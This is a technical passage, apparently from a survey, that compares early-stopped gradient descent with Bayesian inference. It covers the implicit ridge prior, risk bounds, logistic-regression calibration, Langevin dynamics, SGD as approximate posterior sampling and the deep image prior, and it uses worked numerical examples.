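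Gradient descent can supply these draws in overparameterised linear regression without noise, where converged runs from random starts are exact posterior samples. Lyle and colleagues train such a model to convergence on the first data point, then on the first two, and so on. Learning speed here means the number of data points needed, not the number of training steps. The method can be used to compare models but not to decide when to stop, because every run continues to convergence.

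For ordinary neural networks, Lyle and colleagues replace this sum with the sum of the minibatch losses during a single training run. The analogy is closest during the first pass through the data, when each loss comes from examples that the network has not yet trained on. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, small convolutional networks with a lower sum of training losses tended to have a lower test loss. Lyle and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they have no proof that the sum approximates the marginal likelihood of such networks.

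### Whether the marginal likelihood predicts generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that models which train faster do not, in general, have a higher marginal likelihood. They also object more broadly that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. A model can start with a poor prior, learn quickly from the first few examples and then predict very well.

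In the Gaussian example, two priors can lead to nearly the same predictions but very different marginal likelihoods. Suppose one analyst gives θ a prior standard deviation of 1 and another gives it 100. After nine measurements, their predictions for the next one are N(0.9, 1.1) and approximately N(1, 1.11), which differ by only 0.005 nats of KL divergence. But the marginal likelihood is about 60 times as high under the narrower prior. The wide prior gives most of its probability to values far from 1, which lowers its marginal likelihood even though the data soon rule those values out. Lotfi and colleagues note that the marginal likelihood can be much higher for one of two models even when their predictions are identical.

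They accept that the marginal likelihood is well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, and that it often works better than cross-validation for setting the parameters of Gaussian processes, a family of flexible regression models. But they found that it could be negatively correlated with test performance across trained neural network architectures.

Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, help to explain the disagreement. They prove that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation scored by log predictive probability and averaged over every size and choice of held-out set. The average therefore includes tests in which the model has seen almost no data, which matter little to a practitioner who intends to train on the full dataset.

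Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the terms for an initial part of the data and scores only the rest. In the Gaussian example, if the first measurement is 1 and its term is left out, the narrow prior's advantage falls from a factor of about 60 to about 1.1. Lotfi and colleagues report that the conditional version agrees better with generalisation and is useful for choosing large numbers of settings. The user must decide how many terms to leave out. Like validation, the method scores the model on data that come after those used to form the posterior.

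Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the remedy can fail for the same reason as the training-speed measures. Both average performance over part of the learning curve, so they can give a higher score to a model that learns well early but ends up predicting worse. This can happen when the model with the more suitable prior is also further from the process that generated the data. Kirsch shows this on a simple binary regression task. The measures agree with unlimited data, but Kirsch warns that even a large dataset may be too small for them to agree.

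The dispute mainly affects comparisons between models, because changing the stopping time doesn't change the marginal likelihood. The networks in the MNIST experiment differed in size, however, and even the exact marginal likelihood might not have been highest for the network with 300 hidden units.

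## Early stopping compared with an explicit Gaussian prior

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. It is a good benchmark for early stopping because of this exactness and because the fitted parameters of both methods have simple formulas. The comparison uses a gradient descent run that starts at zero, which also follows the mean of the implicit distribution when the random starts average zero.

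### How much of each component training has fitted

As before, the eigenvectors of the Hessian split the problem into independent directions. In a direction with curvature h and best-fitting value m, gradient flow shrinks the distance to m by the factor exp(−ht). A run that starts at zero therefore reaches

θₜ = [1 − exp(−ht)] m

Ridge regression minimises (h/2)(θ − m)² + (λ/2)θ², where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, λ is the precision of the matching prior, meaning one divided by its variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

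θ = [h/(h + λ)] m

Both methods multiply the best-fitting value by a fraction that is close to 1 in steep directions and close to 0 in shallow ones. Ali and colleagues compare them at t = 1/λ, so that the training time equals the prior variance. Both fractions then depend only on ht.

| ht | Fraction fitted by gradient flow | Fraction fitted by ridge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 1.05 |
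| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 1.26 |
| 1.79 | 0.833 | 0.642 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 1.10 |

Gradient flow always fits more than ridge, but at most 1.3 times as much. The fractions they leave unfitted differ far more. At ht = 10, ridge leaves 9% of the best-fitting value unfitted and gradient flow leaves 0.005%.

In the two-parameter example, with curvatures of 9 and 0.09 and a prior variance of 1, ridge fits 90% of the steep component and 8.3% of the shallow one. At time 1, gradient flow fits 99.99% and 8.6%. At time 0.256, it matches ridge's 90% on the steep component but fits only 2.3% of the shallow one.

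Averaging over stopping times removes this difference. *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (Jolakoski, 2026) builds on a known identity between ridge regression and gradient flow with a random stopping time. If the stopping time T has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, the average of exp(−hT) is λ/(h + λ), so the average fitted fraction is h/(h + λ), exactly as in ridge. The fitted fraction rises quickly at first and then levels off, so stopping at the average time gives a larger fitted fraction than averaging over the stopping times, which is why every ratio in the table is above 1.

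Jolakoski describes a process in which a run jumps back to zero at random moments that occur at a constant rate λ. The long-run average over many runs equals the ridge estimate, though no single run settles there. Jumping back at regular intervals produces a different pattern of shrinkage. If the waiting times between jumps are independent draws from one distribution, only the exponential distribution reproduces ridge at every curvature.

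### The prior that early stopping implies

Ridge and gradient flow agree exactly if the strength of the penalty may differ between directions. Let q be the prior precision in a direction with curvature h. The two fractions are equal when h/(h + q) = 1 − exp(−ht), and solving for q gives

q = h/(exp(ht) − 1)

Every point on the gradient-flow path is therefore the MAP estimate for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and this precision in each direction. Ali and colleagues prove this result. They also prove a version for ordinary gradient descent with a step size α below one divided by the largest curvature, where (1 − αh)⁻ᵏ replaces exp(ht) after k steps.

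q is close to 1/t in a nearly flat direction, as in ridge, and much smaller in a steep one. At time 1 in the two-parameter example, the implied prior variance is 1.05 in the shallow direction and 900 in the steep one, so the prior has almost no effect on the parameter that the data determine well. As training continues, the variance grows without limit in every direction and the MAP estimate approaches the converged estimate.

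An ordinary prior should not depend on how many measurements one plans to take or how long a computer runs, but the implied prior depends on both. Stopping at time 0.256 with nine measurements corresponds to a prior variance of 1. If we take 18 measurements and keep the same stopping time, the curvature doubles and the implied prior variance rises to 5.5. If the loss is the average over the measurements instead of the sum, the same change lowers the variance to 0.5. We have learned nothing in either case that would justify a different prior belief. Bayes' rule also gives the same posterior whether the measurements arrive together or in two batches, which is only possible if the prior stays fixed.

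If the inputs are fixed and the stopping time is chosen in advance, the implied prior does not depend on the targets, so one can still treat it as a formal prior. Ali and colleagues use it to show that early-stopped gradient flow is admissible, meaning that no other estimator has an expected error at least as low for every true parameter and lower for some. This argument fails when validation error or the training residuals determine the stopping time, because the prior then depends on the targets.

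The equivalence covers only the point estimate. At time 0.256 the implicit distribution still has only a tenth of the posterior variance.

### Expected error compared with ridge

The risk of an estimate is its expected squared error, averaged over the noise in the data. If the true value in some direction is θ*, the risk of a run stopped at time t is

θ*² exp(−2ht) + [1 − exp(−ht)]²/h

The first term comes from the part of the true value that the model has not yet learned, and the second comes from the noise it has fitted. Replacing exp(−ht) with λ/(h + λ) in the same formula gives the risk of ridge regression.

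The table above contains most of the proof of Ali and colleagues' main result. At t = 1/λ, gradient flow leaves less of the true value unfitted than ridge does, so the first term of its risk is never larger. Its fitted fraction is at most 1.2985 times as large, so the second term is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. Summed over all directions, the risk of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge. This holds for every true parameter, every set of inputs and every stopping time.

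The same bound applies to predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over a spherical prior, in which the coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They wrote that they did not know whether it holds for each true parameter.

The two methods are closer when each uses its best setting. Averaged over a spherical prior, the lowest risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times the lowest risk of ridge. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 Gaussian features, the ratio was 1.0036. In the two-parameter example, no single stopping time suits both directions, but gradient flow stopped at the best overall time has a risk of 1.029, only 1.1% higher than the 1.017 for ridge.

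Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, reach a conclusion more favourable to early stopping. They study errors at new inputs and assume that the linear model is correct, that the signal is not too strong relative to the noise, and that the inputs satisfy conditions that Gaussian inputs meet. For every such problem and every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an error at most a constant times that of ridge, with high probability. The constant does not depend on the number of parameters or observations, although it can exceed 1.69. Ridge has no matching guarantee, because for some problems its error shrinks at a slower power of the sample size than that of early stopping, even with the best penalty.

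Ridge and gradient flow leave different fractions of each component unfitted. To fit 99% of a component with curvature h, ridge needs a penalty of h/99, and it then also fits 50% of any component whose curvature is 100 times smaller. Gradient flow needs a training time of 4.6/h, by which point it has fitted only 4.5% of the shallow component. If the true signal lies mostly in steep directions, ridge fits mostly noise in the shallow ones.

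For example, suppose there is one steep direction, with curvature 9 and a true value of 1, and 100 shallow directions, each with curvature 0.09 and a true value of 0. The lowest possible risk is 0.290 for gradient flow and 0.387 for ridge, which is 33% higher.

Wu and colleagues work out how this advantage grows with the amount of data. In one class of problems, the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction falls at least as fast as i⁻ᵃ, and a number r measures how strongly the true parameters concentrate in the steep directions. With n observations, the error of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as

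n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar))

which is the best rate that any method can guarantee for the class. Ridge achieves the same rate when r is at most 1. For larger r its guaranteed rate stays at n^(−2a/(1 + 2a)), an effect called saturation. With a = 2 and r = 3, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the error by a factor of about 70 for gradient descent and 40 for ridge.

These results are consistent with those of Ali and colleagues, who average over a spherical Gaussian prior when they consider best tuning. Under that prior, ridge regression with the matching penalty gives the posterior mean, which has the lowest average squared error of any estimate, so early stopping cannot beat it. Early stopping has an advantage when the true parameters are concentrated in steep directions. A spherical prior describes such parameters poorly, and the prior that early stopping implies suits them better because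 it has more variance in those directions.

If a spherical Gaussian prior defines the posterior, ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean. An early-stopped run can then predict better than ridge only because that prior does not suit the problem, so its lower prediction error is not evidence that early stopping approximates the posterior well.

Even under a spherical prior, ridge's advantage depends on careful tuning. *Comparing Classes of Estimators* (2021) compares the two methods when the user tries only a fixed, finite set of penalties or stopping times. Gradient descent can then outperform ridge by an arbitrarily large factor. With a constant step size, gradient descent does better than ridge when the curvatures fall slowly from one direction to the next, and worse when they fall quickly.

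### Recovering the implied penalty from trained models

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate the implied penalty from trained parameters, without using the formula. When training stops early, the gradient of the loss is not zero. If the stopped parameters minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss. One can therefore choose a family of penalties and find the member whose gradient cancels it best.

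One test of the method used linear regressions with 1,000 observations and ten coefficients, with training stopped after 500 steps. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix with 55 distinct entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations for them. Combining models trained on ten different datasets recovered the full matrix. A penalty with a single adjustable number also matched the theory closely, and its strength fell towards zero as training continued.

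Using a single trained model, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a simpler penalty with one number for each coefficient. This penalty differed from the theoretical matrix, but minimising the loss with it gave exactly the same parameters as early stopping. Many priors can share one MAP estimate, so a single stopped run is not enough to identify the corresponding prior.

The experiment mainly tests the estimation method, because the formula for linear regression has already been proved. In neural networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, a ridge penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

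*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) studies a slightly more complicated model, in which each regression coefficient is the difference between two products of trainable weights. Across 15 simulated datasets, early-stopped runs and explicitly penalised solutions with the same training error had similar coefficient errors, and longer training corresponded to a weaker penalty. The coefficients themselves may still have differed between the two methods.

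### Other convex losses

For losses other than squared error, there is generally no exact formula for the training path, but it still stays fairly close to the path of MAP estimates. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, show how much follows from one inequality. Suppose the loss L is convex and smooth, the run starts at zero and the step size is small enough. Then for any parameters z,

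L(θₜ) − L(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖θₜ − z‖²)/(2t)

The proof tracks the squared distance from the current iterate to z. Each step of size α reduces this squared distance by at least 2α times the amount by which the new loss exceeds L(z). Because the loss never rises, summing these reductions gives the inequality.

Now let z be the parameters θ_λ that minimise L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ = 1/t. The penalised loss has a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so moving from its minimum to θₜ raises it by at least (λ/2)‖θₜ − θ_λ‖². Combining this fact with the inequality gives

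‖θₜ − θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θₜ‖/√2

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the early-stopped parameter vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one, and that the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees. Both bounds hold at every stopping time and for any convex, smooth loss. They are looser than the bounds for least squares, where the ratio in each direction is between 1 and 1.30.

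Paik and colleagues also compare the penalised losses, which are MAP objectives if L is the negative log-likelihood. They show that, at the early-stopped parameters, the objective for a prior with variance 2t is no higher than the minimum of the objective for a narrower prior with variance t/2. In the Gaussian example at time 0.256, the stopped run has an objective of 0.837 under the wider prior. The minimum is 0.803 for the wider prior and 2.092 for the narrower one. The stopped run is therefore close to optimal for the wider prior, much closer than the theorem guarantees.

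### Why the weights grow in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from a list of inputs x. The probability it assigns to the label is

p(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y xᵀθ))

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The training data are separable if some θ puts every example on the correct side, so that y xᵀθ is positive for all of them. This is always possible in an overparameterised model whose training inputs are linearly independent.

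Doubling such a θ raises the probability of every training label and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore approach zero but not reach it at a finite θ, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger. Their direction, however, converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundary between the two labels is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

The simplest case has one parameter, θ, and one training example, with input 1 and label +1. Suppose the true probability of a positive label at this input is 0.8. Gradient flow starting from θ = 0 satisfies θ + exp(θ) = 1 + t after training time t, so θ eventually grows like log t.

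| Training time | θ | Predicted probability | Training loss | Expected loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4.39 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.842 |
| No stopping | ∞ | 1 | 0 | ∞ |

Once training begins, the model always predicts a positive label and is right 80% of the time. More training does not change that accuracy, but it makes the predicted probability increasingly wrong. By time 100, its expected loss is higher than the untrained model's.

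Like early stopping, an explicit Gaussian prior keeps the parameter finite. With a prior variance of 4.39, equal to the best stopping time, the MAP estimate is 1.10 and the early-stopped value is 1.39. Their ratio, 1.26, is well within the limits of 0.585 and 3.415.

### Calibration and the amount of data needed

Wu and colleagues prove that the same contrast occurs in high-dimensional problems. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model with true parameters θ*. With a suitable stopping time, the expected logistic loss of gradient descent approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. The stopped model's predicted probabilities also approach the true ones, so it is calibrated in the limit. Both results hold for every such problem, including those with more parameters than examples.

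Without early stopping, an overparameterised model's expected logistic loss grows without limit. The model's calibration error, the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant.

Rescaling the weights after training could fix the overconfidence without changing the model's predicted labels. Wu and colleagues therefore also compare classification errors, which do not depend on the length of the weight vector. They consider a broad class of problems in which only a few directions affect the label and the number of dimensions is somewhat larger than the number of examples, n. With high probability, any model that classifies every training example correctly then has an error rate at least a constant divided by √(log n) above the best possible rate. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand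 examples to a trillion.

So the number of examples these models need, including converged gradient descent, grows exponentially as the target error shrinks. For early-stopped gradient descent, it grows at most polynomially under mild conditions. When the true weights and the total variance of the inputs are bounded, using about 16 times as many examples halves the upper bound on its excess error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

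In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters, the logistic loss and the classification error on new data were both close to their best values at a suitable stopping time, and rose as the model began to fit every training label.

Choosing the stopping time in these theorems requires knowing the true parameters. In the simpler version, training stops when the training loss first falls to the loss that θ* would have on the same examples. This resembles stopping regression at the noise level, but a practitioner does not know the training loss of θ*. Similarly, the best time in the one-example case is 4.39 only because the true probability is 0.8, which cannot be determined from a single positive label. Wu and colleagues say their procedure is not a practical algorithm and describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time.

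Their bound on the classification error is also indirect, because it depends on the square root of the excess logistic loss. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) gives a tighter bound when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians. The stopped parameters stay within a ball around the parameters with the lowest expected logistic loss, and inside that ball the excess classification error is at most a constant times the excess logistic loss.

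How closely early stopping matches an explicit Gaussian prior late in training depends on the data. On separable data, the gradient descent weights grow without limit as training continues, the MAP estimate grows without limit as the prior widens, and both approach the same direction. Wu and colleagues show that the distance between the two paths shrinks to zero if the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, span all the directions in the training inputs. They also construct a dataset of two examples for which the distance goes to infinity, although extremely slowly. It grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the weights' length.

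*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* leaves open whether early stopping is ever much better than an explicit penalty in logistic regression, as it can be in linear regression. The proofs for linear regression rely on exact formulas for both estimates, which logistic regression does not have.

### Early stopping near a posterior mean

So far, each stopped run has corresponded to a MAP estimate. When the posterior is Gaussian, the MAP estimate is also the posterior mean, but in other models the two can differ greatly. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case in which early stopping comes closer to the mean.

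In this task, each symbol in a sequence depends on one of the m symbols before it. The probability that each earlier position is the relevant one is given by m positive weights that add up to 1. The transition probabilities between symbols are known, but the weights differ between sequences, and one has to infer them from the sequence itself. The prior is uniform over all sets of weights, so the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate. The best prediction of the next symbol uses the posterior mean of the weights, which has no simple formula in general.

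Ordinary gradient descent could make some weights negative, so D'Angelo and Flammarion use mirror descent, which here multiplies each weight by exp(ηg), where η is the step size and g is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights start out equal, and D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that a single step with η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with the posterior mean to first order when the data contain little evidence about the weights.

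For example, suppose there are two possible positions and one observed symbol, which has probability 0.9 if the first position is the relevant one and 0.1 if the second is. The posterior mean of the first weight is 0.633. One step of mirror descent from equal weights gives 0.630, while training to convergence gives the maximum likelihood estimate, 1.

The step size has to shrink as the evidence accumulates. With ten such observations, the posterior mean is 0.906, but one step with the same η reaches 0.995. D'Angelo and Flammarion derive a step size inversely proportional to the sequence length. In their experiments on long sequences, one step was no longer accurate. A few more steps brought the predictions much closer to those of the posterior mean, but continuing to convergence made them worse again.

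The prior in this task is uniform, so adding it to the loss as a penalty would leave the MAP estimate at the converged solution. The benefit of stopping therefore comes from staying near the starting point, where all the weights are equal. To explain this benefit, D'Angelo and Flammarion suggest, without proof, that early-stopped mirror descent approximately follows a path of entropy-regularised solutions, some of which predict about as well as the posterior mean.

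The experiments also used step sizes found by searching for the predictions closest to the true probabilities. They therefore show that some combination of step size and number of steps works well, but a practitioner who does not know the true probabilities would need another way to choose the combination.

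## What gradient noise changes

So far, almost all the spread between runs has come from their random starts, and training gradually removes it. Noise added at each step can replace the lost spread. With the right amount of noise, the distribution over runs settles at the posterior, and there is no longer a best time to stop.

### Langevin dynamics

Let U(θ) be the negative log joint probability, −log p(θ, x), which is the training loss with the prior's penalty included. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step:

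θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇U(θₜ) + √(2α) ξₜ

Here ξₜ is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each parameter. For small steps, the long-run distribution is the posterior, wherever the runs start.

The loss has to include the prior here because the noise gradually erases any prior information in the starting distribution. In the earlier example of a parameter that doesn't affect the predictions, the penalty shrank the standard deviation from 1 to 0.005 in 50 steps. With Langevin noise, the standard deviation stays close to 1, the correct value.

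Noiseless descent lowers only the expected loss. Langevin dynamics lowers the expected loss minus the entropy, which is the variational lower bound with its sign reversed. In the limit of small steps, the KL divergence from the posterior changes at the rate

d/dt KL(qₜ ‖ p) = −E‖∇log qₜ(θ) − ∇log p(θ | x)‖²

The right side is minus the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log densities. It is negative until the two distributions are equal, so the approximation improves throughout training.

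In the Gaussian example with nine measurements, U has a curvature of 10, so the gradient steps remove 10 nats of entropy per unit of time. The noise adds 1/v nats per unit of time, where v is the current variance. That is only 1 nat at the start, when v is 1, but it rises to 10 when v reaches the posterior variance of 0.1. The two effects then cancel. Starting from the prior, the mean and variance at time t are

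mean = 0.9(1 − exp(−10t)),  variance = 0.1 + 0.9 exp(−20t)

The last column of the table repeats the earlier results for noiseless descent on the likelihood.

| Training time | Langevin mean | Langevin variance | KL divergence, Langevin | KL divergence, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| 0.077 | 0.483 | 0.293 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| 0.154 | 0.707 | 0.141 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.256 | 0.830 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.70 |
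| 0.512 | 0.895 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 2.99 |
| No stopping | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | ∞ |

Noiseless descent is slightly ahead until its best stopping time. Langevin dynamics overtakes noiseless descent's best result at about time 0.17 and keeps improving, so stopping it early saves computing time but has no statistical benefit.

With gradient noise, a single stopping time can also give the correct variance in both steep and shallow directions. The shallow direction, with curvature 0.09, takes about nine times as long to settle as the steep one, but the steep direction keeps its correct variance in the meantime.

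A single Langevin draw is still a poor point estimate. Its expected squared error exceeds the minimum by 0.1 in the long run, compared with 0.010 for the converged estimate. But a Langevin run keeps moving, so one run can supply many draws. In this example, points on the path 0.3 units of time apart have a correlation of only 0.05. Averaging about ten draws at this spacing gives the same expected error as the converged estimate, and averaging more gives a lower one.

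### Temperature, learning rate and batch size

Multiplying the variance of the added noise by T makes the long-run distribution proportional to exp(−U/T) instead of exp(−U). Physicists call T the temperature. At T = 1 the distribution is the posterior, though another temperature may predict better. Lower temperatures give a narrower distribution, and at T = 0 the method is plain gradient descent.

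Few practitioners add noise on purpose, but minibatches create some anyway. Suppose the loss is the average over n training examples, the minibatch size is B, and the gradients of single examples vary around their average with the same variance c in every direction. For small steps near a minimum, minibatch noise then acts like Langevin noise with temperature

T = αnc/(2B)

A larger step size α (the learning rate) raises the temperature, and a larger batch lowers it. For n training examples and batch size B, Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a "noise scale" of α(n/B − 1), or about αn/B when the batch is a small part of the data. This scale is zero when every step uses the full dataset. Momentum with constant γ divides it by 1 − γ, so the common value of 0.9 makes it ten times as large.

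Smith and Le tested this scaling on a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The batch size that gave the highest test accuracy was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, as expected if accuracy depends on the noise scale. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the runs had reached the posterior. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the simple temperature formula holds only in special cases, such as when the noise is about equally strong in every direction.

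### Constant-rate training as a sampler

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens when the noise differs between directions. With a constant learning rate, a run first moves towards the optimum and then keeps moving around it. They assume that near the optimum the loss is quadratic and the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, and that the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous.

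Let A be the Hessian of the average loss, including the prior's penalty, and C the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The long-run distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (α/B) C

The posterior is also Gaussian under these assumptions, with the same centre and covariance A⁻¹/n. The learning rate affects only the overall size of Σ, so Mandt and colleagues choose the rate that minimises the KL divergence. Apart from constants, the divergence is

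αn Tr(C)/(4B) − (D/2) log(α/B)

where D is the number of parameters. The first term is the cost of wandering too far from the optimum, and the second is the reward for entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate:

α* = 2BD/(n Tr(C))

In the Gaussian example, suppose the nine measurements have a variance of 1 around their average and each minibatch contains one of them. The best learning rate is then 2/9, or 0.222, and the predicted long-run variance is 0.1, the same as the posterior variance. A learning rate of 0.02 would give a variance of 0.009.

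With several parameters, one learning rate usually can't match the posterior variance in every direction. If the data come from the model and the dataset is large, C is approximately equal to A. The long-run distribution is then equally wide in every direction, however strongly the data constrain each one. In the two-parameter example, the posterior variances are 0.1 and 0.917. With noise proportional to the curvature, the best learning rate gives a variance of 0.18 in both directions, which is nearly twice the correct value in the steep direction and a fifth of it in the shallow one.

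Preconditioning replaces the single learning rate with a matrix that multiplies each gradient. Using the matrix (2B/n)C⁻¹ corrects the shape and, under the same assumptions, gives exact posterior samples. This matrix has D² entries, too many for a large network, so Mandt and colleagues also tried a diagonal version with a separate learning rate for each parameter.

They tested these methods on linear regressions for wine ratings (4,898 examples) and protein structure (45,730 examples), and on a logistic regression that classified pixels as skin or not (245,057 examples). The table gives the estimated KL divergences from the posterior. Black-box variational inference, included for comparison, fits a Gaussian by maximising the variational lower bound directly.

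| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| Diagonal preconditioning | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| Full preconditioning | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics with minibatches | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The measured covariances agreed well with the equation for Σ, so the theory accurately describes the long-run distribution in these models. But that distribution can still be far from the posterior. With a single learning rate, the divergence on the protein data was about 1,000 nats, although the model had only eight input features. Diagonal preconditioning did worse than a single rate on the skin data. In theory its best setting can never do worse, so at least one of the approximations must have failed on that data.

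Mandt and colleagues also show that averaging the parameters over one pass through the data can correct the shape without a matrix. This requires a correct model, a large dataset and a learning rate high enough for the run to explore the shallow directions during that pass. Each pass then gives about one independent posterior sample. They argue that no method that uses the data only through minibatch gradients can do better. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) extends the constant-rate method to problems where the unknown is a function.

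### Two sources of spread

The long-run spread in Mandt and colleagues' theory comes from minibatch noise and remains for as long as training continues at a constant learning rate, while the spread that Maclaurin and colleagues study comes from the random start and fades. In the Gaussian example with a learning rate of 0.222, if two runs see the same minibatches, each step multiplies the distance between them by 0.75. After 20 steps, the random start contributes a variance of about 0.00001, while the noise contributes slightly more than 0.1. The entropy calculation described earlier tracks only the spread from the start, because it treats the order of the minibatches as fixed.

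An ordinary training run has both kinds of spread, so the benefit of early stopping depends on how strong the noise is. With a learning rate of 0.02, the total variance in the example falls from 1 to 0.009, passing the posterior variance on the way. If the noise is close to Gaussian, the KL divergence falls to a minimum of 0.26 after about 68 steps, then rises to 0.74 in the long run. Early stopping still gives a better approximation, but the divergence no longer grows without limit as training continues.

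Early stopping no longer helps once the noise gets close enough to the Langevin level. In this example, it improves the approximation only if the long-run variance is below about 0.054, roughly half the posterior variance. That corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.11. At higher rates, up to the one at which the long-run distribution matches the posterior, the KL divergence falls throughout training.

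### The deep image prior

The deep image prior restores a damaged photograph without a training set. It trains a randomly initialised convolutional network to reproduce the damaged image from an input of random noise. Such networks tend to produce smooth images, so the output resembles the clean image before it begins to reproduce the damage. Ulyanov and colleagues, who introduced the method, used early stopping to keep the clean version.

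In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) compared early stopping with Langevin dynamics on two tasks. For denoising, they added Gaussian noise to nine colour images. For inpainting, they deleted half the pixels of eleven greyscale images and had the network fill them in. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which a gain of 3 decibels means about half the mean squared error.

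Plain descent improved the image at first and then made it worse, until the network reproduced the noise almost perfectly. Adding weight decay, which turns the converged solution into a MAP estimate, did not prevent this. The quality of the Langevin samples stayed stable after an initial period, and the error between the output and the noisy image settled near the actual noise level. The discrepancy principle stops training at about that error, but the Langevin runs stayed there without a stopping rule.

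| Method | Denoising PSNR | Inpainting PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Descent, stopped early | 28.08 | 31.23 |
| Same, with outputs averaged over recent steps | 29.10 | 31.34 |
| Descent with noise added to the input, stopped early | 28.81 | 33.21 |
| Same, with outputs averaged over recent steps | 30.33 | 33.77 |
| Langevin dynamics, samples averaged | 30.81 | 34.51 |

Cheng and colleagues chose the stopping times for the first four methods using the true images, which wouldn't be available in practice, but Langevin dynamics still performed best. Its lead over the best early-stopped method corresponds to a mean squared error about 10% lower for denoising and 16% lower for inpainting. Its lead over plain early stopping is larger, but part of that comes from averaging, which alone improved the early-stopped denoising results by 1 decibel.

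The result fits the Gaussian example, in which posterior draws predict well only when averaged. It is weaker evidence that the draws came from the exact posterior. Cheng and colleagues could check that only for small networks. BM3D, an older denoising method that uses no neural network, scored 31.68, higher than all five methods.

Whether weight decay prevents overfitting may depend on its strength. In Smith and Le's experiment with 1,000 digits, the test loss of a network with no penalty eventually rose for both small and full batches. With a penalty of 0.1, it did not rise, and they concluded that early stopping was unnecessary. An explicit prior can therefore be enough to prevent overfitting, even without sampling. Cheng and colleagues used a far smaller penalty for their Langevin runs, about 0.00000005 for an image of a million pixels, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because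 the losses differ.

Langevin dynamics needed 20,000 denoising steps, while the early-stopped runs took 500 or 1,800. The extra computation may help explain why early stopping remains common for this problem. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, still describe it as essential. They show that two independently damaged copies of an image would allow almost ideal stopping, and they construct artificial substitutes for the second copy.

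### Noise that varies with direction and position

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that Langevin dynamics is not the small-step limit of ordinary minibatch training. Langevin noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points, while the strength of minibatch noise depends on the direction and the current parameters.

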